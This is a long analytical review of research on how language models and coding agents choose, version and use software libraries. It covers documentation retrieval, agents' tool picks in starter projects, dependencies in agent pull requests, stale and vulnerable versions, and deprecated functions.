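Giving a model the wrong documentation page can be worse than giving it none. Jain and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a search that found the right page only half the time. The share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid rose from 39% to 48% for rare functions but fell from 94% to 55% for common ones. The researchers then supplied documentation only when the model had named a function that did not exist or had given the name a low probability. The valid share returned to 94% for common functions but reached only 55% for rare ones.

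Even a search that finds all the right documentation may not be enough for a model to use a new library correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested models on two libraries released in 2024 and supplied the specification of every function that each task needed. With the specifications, DeepSeek-V3's success rate on one library, numba-cuda, rose only from 30% to 39%. In some failures, a model left out a required step, such as converting a list of numbers into the library's own format, even though it had been given the specification for that step.

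Those specifications described the functions but did not show them in use, which may partly explain the disappointing result. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 856 functions that were new to them. Examples of use helped more than any other single kind of information. Adding a description of each function's inputs and outputs to the examples brought the models close to their results with all the available information.

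Models also have these problems with popular libraries when the function is new. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on 270 functions that libraries such as NumPy and pandas had added, changed or replaced after December 2023. When the models were given only a short description of the change, 43% of the answers that tried to follow it ran successfully. Full documentation raised this to 66%.

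Giving a model documentation helps more when its code is also checked. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks up documentation, writes code, checks it and sends errors back for correction. They tested it on 300 tasks using fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain. The share of programs that compiled and used the libraries properly rose from 81% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 77% for Llama 3, narrowing the gap between the models from 20 points to 8. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system reached 83%, compared with 75% without the documentation and 78% without the component that reviewed the code. The researchers did not measure whether the programs did their jobs correctly.

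### One attempt or several

Most of these tests count how often code works, and several allow only one attempt. This favours familiar tools. Suppose, using invented numbers, that code written with a familiar tool works 90% of the time and is worth 0.7 when it does. Code written with a less familiar tool works 60% of the time but is worth 1.0, perhaps because it runs faster. Code that does not work is worth nothing. With one attempt, the familiar tool has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the other has 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60, so the familiar tool is the better choice.

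Now suppose that an agent can make up to three independent attempts, and that a reliable test tells it when one has worked. All three attempts fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 for A and 0.4³ = 0.064 for B. The expected values become:

A: (1 − 0.001) × 0.7 ≈ 0.70

B: (1 − 0.064) × 1.0 ≈ 0.94

B now does clearly better. Extra attempts raise the chance of getting a working program but don't improve its quality, so A gains little because it already worked nearly every time. The argument for familiar tools is therefore stronger for a chat model that answers once than for an agent that tests its work. However, B uses 1.56 attempts on average and A uses 1.11, and the example doesn't count the extra attempts against B.

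It also depends on B being better than A when both work. The studies in this section measure success rates, like the 90% and the 60%, but not how good the working results are, like the 0.7 and the 1.0. If the two tools were equally good when they worked, A would be the better choice however many attempts the agent had.

The assumption that attempts are independent is more doubtful, because a model that does not know how a library works may make the same mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, when given the specifications for numba-cuda, solved 39% of tasks in one attempt and 42% in three. If every attempt at every task had an independent 39% chance of success, it would have solved 77% in three attempts. In the invented example, B must succeed within three attempts more than 70% of the time to beat A. If B always worked on the same 60% of tasks and never on the rest,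 further attempts would not help and A would stay ahead.

The comparison also depends on how accurate the test is. If the test wrongly passes half of all failed attempts and the agent stops at the first pass, B still leads by 0.74 to 0.66. But about 25% of B's users would receive broken code that had passed the test, compared with 5% of A's. For a payment system, this difference could easily reverse the choice. Agents are also prone to stop checking too soon. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), agents had to work out what unfamiliar functions do by trying them. No model understood more than 45% of the functions, and overconfidence was a common reason for failure.

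Real agents can learn from a failed attempt, which the example leaves out. Two studies of deliberately strange programming languages suggest how much this can matter. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 problems that the best of the models solved every time in Python. One of the languages it tested was Befunge-98, in which a program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. When GPT-5.4 had the documentation but could not run its code, it solved 5% of the problems in one attempt and 9% in eight separate attempts. When it could see the errors and revise its answer up to five times, it solved 11%.

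*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested full coding agents on the same problems. The agents could keep files, write their own tools and run code any number of times before submitting up to three answers. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in Befunge-98 and averaged 99.7% across four languages, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. These languages are much harder to use than an ordinary new library, so the results suggest that a strong agent can overcome a lot of unfamiliarity.

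In the two hardest languages, the agents often did this by writing Python programs that generated the code they needed. When the researchers forbade this in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29. Familiarity with Python still mattered, even though the finished program was in the language the task required.

Weaker agents gained much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 5% of the problems in each of those two languages, and letting it run its code more often made almost no difference. It makes sense for an agent like that to use familiar tools, even when it can test its work.

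## What coding agents install in new projects

When a coding agent starts a new project, it has to choose a database, a testing tool and perhaps a payment service before there is much code to guide it. The most detailed trials come from Amplifying. In the first, published in February 2026, Ong and Vikati gave Claude Code four small starter projects: a web application in Next.js (a framework built on React), a Python service in FastAPI, a React application that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line program for Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside the browser). The requests named no tools. Some asked for a feature ("add user authentication") and others for advice ("i need a database, what should i use").

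The requests covered 20 categories of tool, though not every category suited every project. Ong and Vikati worded each request in five ways and ran each wording three times on each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). They reset the project after every request and collected 2,430 responses. Another Claude Code agent read the responses and identified the main tool put forward in 2,073 of them. In more than half of the rest, the model being tested had asked a question or requested permission instead of choosing a tool. In July 2026 Amplifying published *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a rerun of the same prompts on two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

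A recorded pick is what the response proposed, which the agent did not always install. In one answer that Amplifying presents as a choice of Redis, Sonnet 4.5 only described its planned changes and asked for permission to make them. Some picks are also misclassified. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the February records by hand, and about 85% were right.

Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells measurements to tool companies showing how often agents choose their products. It has published the February prompts, responses and classifications, so others can check them.

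### Strong favourites and missing names

In some categories, one tool received almost all the picks in February. GitHub Actions, which tests and deploys code automatically when it changes, took 152 of the 162 identified picks in its category (94%). Stripe took 64 of 70 for payments (91%), and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons, menus and other interface parts, took 64 of 71 (90%). For both the Next.js and the React project, every deployment answer was Vercel, a hosting company.

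These results resemble the strong defaults that Twist and colleagues found in older models, but several of the best-known JavaScript tools hardly appeared. Redux, a long-established React library for managing an application's changing data, received none of the 88 picks in that category, while its newer rival Zustand received 65%. Jest, an established testing tool, received 4% of picks in its category, while Vitest received 59%. The gap is wider when the Python project, where every pick was a Python tool, is excluded, with Vitest receiving 101 of 127 picks and Jest seven.

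The agents never picked Express, a web server framework for Node.js, but this is weaker evidence than the results for Redux and Jest. The relevant category covered only three of the starter projects. One used Next.js and another used FastAPI, which both handle web requests themselves, and the third had no server. Redux and Jest would have suited the projects where the agents did not choose them.

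The models also mentioned tools they did not choose. Jest was the second choice in 31 answers, and Redux came up in 23 without being recommended. The rerun on Fable 5 shows the same pattern on a larger scale. SendGrid, an email service, appeared in 55% of Fable's answers about email but was never chosen. Celery appeared as an alternative or a passing mention in 59% of the answers about background jobs (work a program does outside the user's request) and was chosen in 6%. A tool can therefore be familiar enough for a model to mention regularly without being its default.

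The starter project also determines many of the picks. Agents always chose FastAPI for the web interface of the FastAPI project, which already used it. In the rerun, the most common pick differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. Fable mostly chose Resend, a commercial service, to send email from the Next.js project, but wrote its own email code for the Python project. A percentage pooled across projects mostly reflects which projects the researchers included.

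Pooling also affects the agreement between models. Ong and Vikati separated JavaScript from Python and report that the three February models had the same favourite in 18 of 20 categories. In their results for individual projects, all three models had the same favourite in 38 of 54 combinations of project and category, or 70%.

### Newer tools, or fewer tools

The February models differed most over the ORM, a library that lets a program work with a database through ordinary objects in its own language. In the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma (from 2019) in 79% of its identified answers and Drizzle (from 2022) in 21%. Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle in 60%, and Opus 4.6 chose it every time.

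These figures are based on few answers. With five wordings and three runs of each, a model could give at most 15 answers. The published shares correspond to Sonnet 4.5 choosing Prisma in 11 of 14 answers and Opus 4.6 choosing it in none of 15. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the answers come from only five distinct prompts, all about one type of library in one project.

Ong and Vikati see this as the clearest case of a general pattern in which newer models choose newer tools. The table compares their main examples, and two other categories, with Fable 5's answers from the rerun. Each cell gives the most common pick and its share of the identified answers.

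| Category and project | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM, Next.js | Prisma 79% | Drizzle 60% | Drizzle 100% | Drizzle 93% |
| ORM, Python | SQLModel 77% | SQLModel 67% | SQLModel 75% | SQLAlchemy 73% |
| Background jobs, Next.js | BullMQ 50% | BullMQ 56% | Inngest 50% | Inngest 67% |
| Background jobs, Python | Celery 100% | FastAPI's own 38% | FastAPI's own 44% | ARQ 45% |
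| Caching, Next.js | Redis 46% | Next.js's own or custom code, 44% each | Next.js's own 54% | Custom code 60% |
| Caching, Python | Redis 93% | Redis 46% | Custom code 50% | Custom code 54% |
| Deployment, Python | Railway 75% | Railway 86% | Railway 85% | Docker 43% |

Only some of these rows fit the pattern. The February change from BullMQ to Inngest reflects a difference of one pick in ten. Sonnet 4.5 chose BullMQ five times and Inngest four times, while Opus 4.6 chose BullMQ four times and Inngest five times. A built-in FastAPI feature replaced Celery, and either Next.js's own cache or code the model wrote itself replaced Redis. Those changes reduce the number of outside tools in the project, whatever the age of the replacement. In two rows, Fable 5 chose an older tool than its predecessors had. It picked SQLAlchemy instead of SQLModel, which is built on SQLAlchemy, and Docker instead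 of Railway.

The cause is also less clear than the February report suggests. Ong and Vikati attributed the shift to more recent training data, but the July rerun lists the same cut-off, August 2025, for all three February models, so the cut-off date alone can't explain why Prisma fell from 79% to 0% among them. Sonnet 4.5 also belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models than Opus, so the models compared differ in size as well as age.

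### Writing the code instead

The models wrote custom code instead of using an existing product in 252 of the 2,073 February picks (12%). That is more than any single tool received, although custom code could be picked in every category and GitHub Actions in only one. Ong later wrote in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that custom code was the top pick in 12 of the 20 categories. In the February data, it appears in 12 categories but leads in only three: feature flags, authentication and, narrowly, real-time updates.

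Code classified as "custom" can include libraries that the agent installed. Ong and Vikati classify all the sign-in code for the Python project as custom, yet it uses two libraries, passlib and python-jose, for passwords and login tokens instead of a ready-made authentication product. The count of custom answers probably also includes some mistakes, since about a fifth of the 50 they reviewed were ambiguous.

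In the rerun, custom code rose to 21.4% of Fable 5's picks and 20.5% of Opus 4.8's, from 11% for Sonnet 4.5, 11.8% for Opus 4.5 and 13.7% for Opus 4.6. The rerun calculates all five shares from identified picks only. The February report gives lower figures for the three earlier models (9.5%, 10.2% and 11.4%) because it divides the same counts by all 810 responses from each model. Comparing those with Fable's 21.4% would exaggerate the increase. Fable's share of all responses is 20.1%, so the rate roughly doubled from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable on either basis.

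Amplifying reports that the rise also holds within individual categories. Its figures support this for some categories more than others:

| Custom code as a share of identified picks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Recording errors and performance | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
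| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

The first two rows rise with every model. Email ends about where it began, and feature flags peak with Opus 4.6. Each percentage is again based on few answers. For example, Fable's 57% for caching is 16 out of 28.

Amplifying attributes the habit to a generation of models, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 have the same training cut-off and nearly the same rate. A change in Claude Code could instead explain it, since Amplifying tested the three older models in February and Opus 4.8 in June. Ong quotes a version of Claude Code's system prompt with instructions to use a project's existing libraries and "NEVER assume that a given library is available". In a nearly empty project, those instructions could lead a model to write its own code. Running an old and a new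 model in the same version of Claude Code would separate the two explanations.

The wording of the request affects the choice at least as much as the model does. When asked which feature-flag service to use, Fable chose PostHog, a product-analytics company that also offers flags, in all nine answers. In the 36 answers to the other four wordings, it wrote its own system 32 times. If more of the prompts had asked for a service, the measured rate of custom code would have been much lower.

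### What the custom code looks like

A model can mention a specific tool even when it writes its own code, as Fable did with caching. A cache keeps recent results so that the program doesn't have to compute or fetch them again. When asked to add one to the Python project, Fable wrote a small in-memory store that discards each entry after 30 seconds by default. It called this "the right fit for a single-process deployment" and added that Redis could replace it later. If several copies of the program run at once, each has its own in-memory cache, whereas Redis gives them a shared one.

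Fable named Redis as the later replacement in all 16 of its custom caches. Across all categories, it named a possible replacement product in 53 of its 163 custom builds (32.5%). Amplifying calls these deferred sales, but it did not follow the projects to see whether anyone switched. These notes are better evidence of the model's reasoning than of future Redis sales.

For a small project that runs as one process, the home-made cache may well be the better choice. It adds nothing to install or operate, which fits McKinley's advice to look first for a solution that needs no new technology. Authentication is a harder case. In the React project, Fable usually kept sign-in data in the user's browser. In one answer, it explained that Supabase, a hosted database and sign-in service, needs an account and keys that only the user can create. But users can alter anything that runs in their own browser,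 so a sign-in system that exists only there can work for a demonstration but cannot protect real accounts. Amplifying advises developers to take a second look at custom authentication.

That answer also suggests that the trial was biased against services that require an account. Nobody was present to open one, so these services were harder to use than they would be for a developer who already has access keys.

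None of these trials measured whether the custom code or the chosen tools worked better. That would require building the same feature both ways and comparing faults, speed and later maintenance. The closest measure of a drawback in the February data is response time. It averaged 32 seconds for deployment, where the models mostly named a host, and 245 seconds for authentication, where they often wrote the system themselves.

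### Agreement on building, less on brands

Amplifying also compared the most common answers of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 248 prompts. The two models agreed on whether to write custom code for 95% of the prompts and on the exact tool for 80%. If each had written custom code for a random fifth of the prompts, they would have agreed on that decision about two-thirds of the time, so the 95% agreement reflects a shared habit and not just that both usually install something.

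The models sometimes differed sharply over brands. For interface parts in the React project, Fable chose Mantine in all ten of its identified answers, while Opus 4.8 recommended shadcn/ui. As a result, shadcn/ui's share fell from 90% in February to 52% with Fable, although it was still chosen every time in the Next.js project. GitHub Actions and Stripe both rose to 100%. Amplifying suggests that tools of this second kind last because a model cannot rebuild them in an afternoon. That is plausible for Stripe, which depends on links with banks and card networks, but Fable also installed a set of buttons and menus, which is fairly easy to write.

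### Codex and other agents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also often writes custom code instead of installing an existing tool. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave 60 prompts to Codex running GPT-5.3 and to Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The trial used five starter projects and 12 categories, nearly all of them different from the February ones, and yielded 1,452 picks. The two agents had the same favourite in seven categories, which was custom code in six and Grafana, for collecting logs, in the seventh.

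Custom code made up 28% of Codex's picks and 33% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's share was more than double the same Claude model's 13.7% in February. The new categories included several that suit custom code, such as user permissions. Ong also counted an answer as custom whenever the agent wrote code, regardless of which tools its explanation mentioned. Comparing Codex's 28% with Fable's 21.4% therefore can't show which writes more custom code.

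Lack of access to a package registry may also have led Codex to write custom code. In one published answer, it wrote its own access control and then noted that it could not reach the npm registry from its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. Without this access, an agent cannot install a new package or test code that uses one. If the restriction applied throughout the trial, it would have made Codex more likely to write custom code.

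Both agents tended to use a framework's customary library for a job when it had one. They wrote their own access control in most answers for four of the five projects, but for the Ruby on Rails project, Codex chose the library Pundit in 80% of answers and Claude Code in 73%. The agents differed most in their choice of JavaScript runtime, with Claude Code choosing Bun in 63% of answers and Codex in 13%. Codex chose Statsig for feature flags in 27% of answers, and Claude Code never did. Anthropic owns Bun and OpenAI owns Statsig, but these differences don't show that ownership caused them.

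The March classifications are more reliable than the February ones because Ong reviewed all 1,470 responses by hand. The review changed 224, or about 15%, of the tools that an automatic search had recorded. Errors at that rate would not overturn GitHub Actions' lead, with its 94% share, but they could easily reverse a lead of one or two answers.

The language of the question can also affect which tools a model picks. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese. The answers differed between the two languages. In English, the three models mostly agreed, and Western tools made up about 96% of the Chinese models' main picks.

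### Trials by others

Armature, a company that sells marketing services to makers of developer tools, ran a larger trial. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Armature ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and published 5,292 of them. The agents wrote and ran code, and a second model played the user and answered their questions. All three agents chose the same product in only 42% of cases. Claude Code wrote its own solution in 19% of sessions, and the other two did so in about 10%.

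Some of Armature's results match Amplifying's. Agents chose Stripe in nine out of ten payment tasks and never chose PayPal, though it came up in 139 sessions. Other results differ because the two firms count differently. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, made up 66% of the database picks in Armature's study but none in Amplifying's rerun. A third of Fable's database answers in the rerun mentioned Neon, but Amplifying counted PostgreSQL itself as the pick. Armature also found that Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions and Claude Code in about 30%, which may partly explain why the two agents' picks differ.

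Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, extended Amplifying's method to other models and many more kinds of product in its *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026). Seven combinations of model and agent answered six wordings of a question in each of 161 categories. They recommended products rather than installing them, and most of the questions asked for a product, so custom code rarely came up. Some of the February results still reappeared. Vitest, PostgreSQL and the package installer pnpm were each the first choice in all 42 answers in their categories. Jest appeared in all 42 testing answers but was never first.

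Other favourites did not come first. CircleCI narrowly beat GitHub Actions, MUI narrowly beat shadcn/ui, and Render led for deployment with all seven combinations, including one that used a Fable model. The tracker also weakens the idea that newer models always recommend newer tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put Drizzle first in five of six answers, while the later GPT-6 Astra put Prisma first in five of six. Latent Space used Astra, one of the tested models, to extract the recommendations from the answers.

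Academic researchers have begun to study agents' defaults in more controlled experiments. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) removed every existing example of a feature from a project before asking agents to add it. It ran each agent several times on fresh copies of the project and defined the agent's default as the option it chose in more than half of the runs. The choices were details of the code, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text (all four models returned a number). The same procedure would work for libraries and would reduce the starter project's influence, which complicates Amplifying's figures.

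*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned independent trial of whether agents write a capability themselves or import a library for it. The agents will face this choice at every stage of five projects, including a web server and a message broker. Each project has five stages and will be built in both Python and JavaScript. Each stage comes with tests, so the trial could show whether the agent's choice led to working code, which none of the company studies measured. The researchers have not yet published results.

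## What agents import and which versions they use

Amplifying's trials began with nearly empty projects, but coding agents also work in projects that already have their libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests that OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened in 1,832 GitHub projects. Scripts searched each pull request's added lines for imports and new entries in the project's manifest.

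| | TypeScript and JavaScript | Python | Go | C# | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 7,480 | 7,190 | 10,107 | 1,983 | 26,760 |
| Imported any library | 40.0% | 37.8% | 12.6% | 45.5% | 29.5% |
| Imported an external library | 38.1% | 26.6% | 3.2% | 37.2% | 21.8% |
| Added a dependency | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Dependencies added | 95 | 1,237 | 203 | 593 | 2,128 |
| Share of those that state a version | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 46.9% | 75.0% |
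| Distinct external libraries imported | 2,495 | 948 | 314 | 231 | 3,988 |

### Where the variety comes from

The total of 3,988 external libraries seems to contradict the controlled tests, in which no model used more than 39. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents use a wider range because they can see the whole project and have more autonomy. But in an existing project, somebody has usually chosen the main libraries already. An agent that adds a page to a React site has to import React, and the scripts counted that import as if it were a free choice. React appeared in 1,013 pull requests, more than a third of the TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests that imported any external library.

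Pooling many projects also produces variety. The total is about 2.2 libraries per project. An agent that used whatever each project already contained could easily reach that total, and so could one that picked the same testing tool whenever a project left the choice open. The total therefore can't show whether agents have strong defaults.

Some of the libraries counted as external are probably the projects' own code. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, was the third most imported Python library, and Microsoft's `typescript-go` made the top ten for Go. Both are GitHub projects, and code inside such a project can import other parts of it by the project's public name. Twist and Zhang left out Rust because they could not tell internal and external imports apart in that language.

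Import counts can also mislead when comparing rival tools. Vitest was the second most imported TypeScript library, with 483 pull requests, while Jest did not make the top ten. Tests written for Jest usually need no import line, so the scripts would have missed many of them, which makes the gap weak support for the preference for Vitest seen in Amplifying's trials.

New dependencies are better evidence of what agents choose. The agents added 1,119 distinct packages in 2,128 additions, although Twist and Zhang attribute much of this variety to a few pull requests that created whole projects. The Python packages that agents added most often were familiar ones such as Requests, NumPy and pandas. Requests, the most common, appeared in only 24 of the 200 Python pull requests that added a dependency. Because those pull requests did many different jobs, agents could still have a strong default for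 each job even though no package appeared in a large share of them.

### How often agents add dependencies

The finding that agents rarely add dependencies depends heavily on the counting method. Singla and colleagues used the larger collection from which Twist and Zhang drew their sample. They found 53,277 dependency changes in the agents' pull requests and classified 45% of them, or about 24,000, as additions. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 additions.

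Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but their collection has only about a quarter more agent pull requests, which probably doesn't explain an elevenfold difference. Both groups searched manifests for text patterns, so Twist and Zhang may have missed many additions, or Singla and colleagues may have counted too many. Twist and Zhang's figure for TypeScript and JavaScript looks especially low, with only nine pull requests adding a dependency although 2,847 imported an external library. A few very large pull requests could also account for many of the 24,000 additions, so the larger count can't be used to correct the 1.3%.

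The share of added dependencies that state a version, 75%, depends partly on file formats and tools. Go's manifest requires a version and npm's install command writes one automatically, so the two 100% figures are weak evidence of the agents' habits. The figure for C# may be low partly because some projects keep versions in a separate file that the scripts did not read.

The sample is also old and dominated by one agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) dates the pull requests to between December 2024 and July 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts 33,596 agent pull requests in the full collection, of which 21,799 came from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

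All the sampled projects had more than 100 GitHub stars. These projects have probably settled more of their library choices than new or private ones, and their maintainers may be stricter about new dependencies. The results mostly describe early versions of Codex working in established projects.

### Old versions in new code

After choosing a library, an agent has to choose a version. A version that was current for a long time may appear in training data far more often than the latest one, so a model that relies on memory may pick the old version for the same reason it picks a familiar library.

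Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested this on two recent agents: Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems (a registry and its tools). Each task required a feature that one of the ecosystem's most downloaded packages could provide, but the task descriptions didn't mention dependencies. Each agent attempted every task three times.

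A declared version counts as stale here if it rules out the package's latest release as of 2 October 2026. For example, `requests==2.31.0` is stale because it allows only that release, while `requests>=2.31.0` is not, because it also allows newer ones. Opus declared a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
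|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

These totals leave out runs where the agent did not declare the expected package. Opus declared no dependency in 34 of its 180 runs, including 21 of the 30 npm runs, so recent agents often do without a package even when a very popular one is available.

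GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. A GitHub Actions file lists ready-made steps with their versions, and there is no install command that looks up the latest version. Both agents typed versions from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. With the `v4` label, the project gets new releases within version 4 but doesn't move to versions 5, 6 or 7.

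In the other ecosystems, the results depended mainly on whether the agent looked up the version. Commands such as `go get` and `cargo add` can fetch the latest release without the model knowing its number. The agents used no equivalent command for Maven, but Opus consulted the Maven registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14. A model that has learned an outdated version can therefore still produce an up-to-date project if the agent's tools supply the current number.

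The agents chose some of the stale versions deliberately. One task involved a project for Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language that still worked with it. DeepSeek found a suitable release by trying successively older ones.

### A check that blocks stale versions

Sharma and colleagues also built a program called YUL as a remedy. When an agent tries to write a manifest or run an install command that names a version, YUL looks up each dependency in its registry. If a version is stale or the package does not exist, YUL blocks the action and returns a message that explains the problem and gives the latest version number, if there is one. The agent then tries again.

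The researchers tested YUL in a separate set of runs. Opus first tried to declare a stale version in 42 of 144 valid runs, and ended with the latest release in 39 of those 42. DeepSeek did so in 54 of 148 runs and ended with the latest release in 52. (The counts of 42 and 54 match those from the runs without YUL by coincidence.)

Two of the three failures with Opus involved a part of the Cargo manifest that YUL did not read, and the third was a deliberate choice for compatibility. The two failures with DeepSeek occurred because YUL recommended releases newer than the model's training data, and DeepSeek suspected that the message was an attack. In one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". It voiced similar suspicions in 11 runs but usually accepted the new version.

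This suspicion never appeared in Opus's output, perhaps because Claude Code's system prompt has an instruction to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user. OpenCode showed the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without explaining its source. A correction from outside the model may therefore work better if the agent states where it came from.

YUL's success rate measures only whether the agent ended with the latest release. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether the finished programs worked. A new release may change or remove functions that the model learned from an older one, so updating the version number without updating the code could break a program.

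### Versions chosen entirely from memory

Models without tools show the habit more clearly. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version beside each import. Across all the models, 75% of the versions given for Requests were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3.

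The median version was between 9 and 31 months older than the model's training cut-off, and about 16 months older for GPT-5.4. The researchers also attribute this to how often older releases appear in the training data. But three-quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, and their wording may have pointed the models towards older versions. The 31-month figure is also doubtful because the researchers got that model's cut-off date by asking the model.

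Old versions often kept the code from running. In a separate test on 724 BigCodeBench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's code passed 18% of the tasks with the versions the model chose and 52% when the prompt supplied versions. The test used Python 3.12, which no longer includes `distutils`, a module many older packages rely on. GPT-5.4 was an exception, passing 49% with its own versions and 47% with the supplied ones.

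### Outdated functions

Models can also use an outdated function from a current library. Developers mark a function as deprecated when they want programmers to stop using it, often because they plan to remove it. For instance, PyTorch's developers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021.

An early study of this problem, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, on 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements. Each model had to continue real code from GitHub that was cut off just before a call to one of these functions. Most continuations used neither function. Of those that used one, 25 to 38% used the deprecated one, depending on the model.

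The surrounding code had a much larger effect than the choice of model. The models chose the deprecated function in 70 to 90% of cases when the original code had used it, but in only 9 to 18% when the original had used the replacement. The overall rate therefore depends on how many examples of each kind the researchers included. Public code contains both functions, and the models had evidently learned what kind of code usually surrounds each one. For the same reason, an agent that extends an old project may continue its outdated style, even if it would use the newer function in a new project.

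Newer models still have more trouble with functions that change. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested 13 models on many versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 averaged 92% on functions that had stayed the same and 86% on those that developers had added, removed or altered. The gap was widest for the most recent library releases.

When the models chose the wrong function, they tended to choose a common one that exists in most versions of the library, and rarely one that exists only in another version. This resembles their default to popular libraries. An agent may find this mistake hard to detect, because a call to the wrong but valid function may run without any warning. By contrast, calling a function that no longer exists causes an error, which gives the agent a reason to look up the documentation.

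Stating the library's version in the prompt did not help, apparently because the models could not match functions to versions. Describing the required function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, though some of that gain may come from making the request clearer. Three of the models did better when they could reason first, but the gap between changed and unchanged functions remained. The models had no tools in any of these tests.

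Even when the prompt explains a change, a model may not follow it. In Ashik and colleagues' tests of older models, 16% of the answers that failed to adopt a change used the old function, and 42% left out the function they were supposed to demonstrate.

### Known vulnerabilities

An old version is most worrying when it contains a published security flaw. Singla and colleagues found 924 cases in which an agent adding or updating a dependency chose a version with a known vulnerability. A fixed version already existed in 87% of these cases. The fix required moving to a new major version in 37% of the agents' cases, compared with 13% when humans made the choice. Moving to a new major version often means changing the program's code.

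The agents' pull requests fixed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while the human ones fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. This comparison probably makes the agents look worse than they are. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for the agents, so many of the human ones may have been routine upgrades, which tend to remove vulnerabilities.

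Agents can get vulnerable versions from a project's manifest as well as from the model's memory. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that in all 270 runs of one test, agents installed the vulnerable versions already listed in the manifest.

Wang, Wu and colleagues report much higher rates. When they asked models for a version beside each import, the share of tasks with at least one library version with a known vulnerability ranged from 37 to 56% across models. These figures overstate the risk in ordinary code because the researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability.

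When a model gave no version, the researchers also assigned the latest release as of February 2026. That probably explains why Django 6.0.1 tops their list of vulnerable choices for all ten models, including some whose training data ended in 2024. When the researchers asked for a manifest instead, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of library uses, yet 28% of its tasks still counted as vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable versions in those tasks must have been the latest releases, so updating does not remove every known flaw.

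Listing suitable versions in the prompt reduced the models' use of vulnerable versions much more than telling them to avoid vulnerable versions. With the warning, the share of tasks with a vulnerable version fell only from 46% to 44% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 51% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt listed suitable versions, the shares fell to 11% and 15%, respectively.

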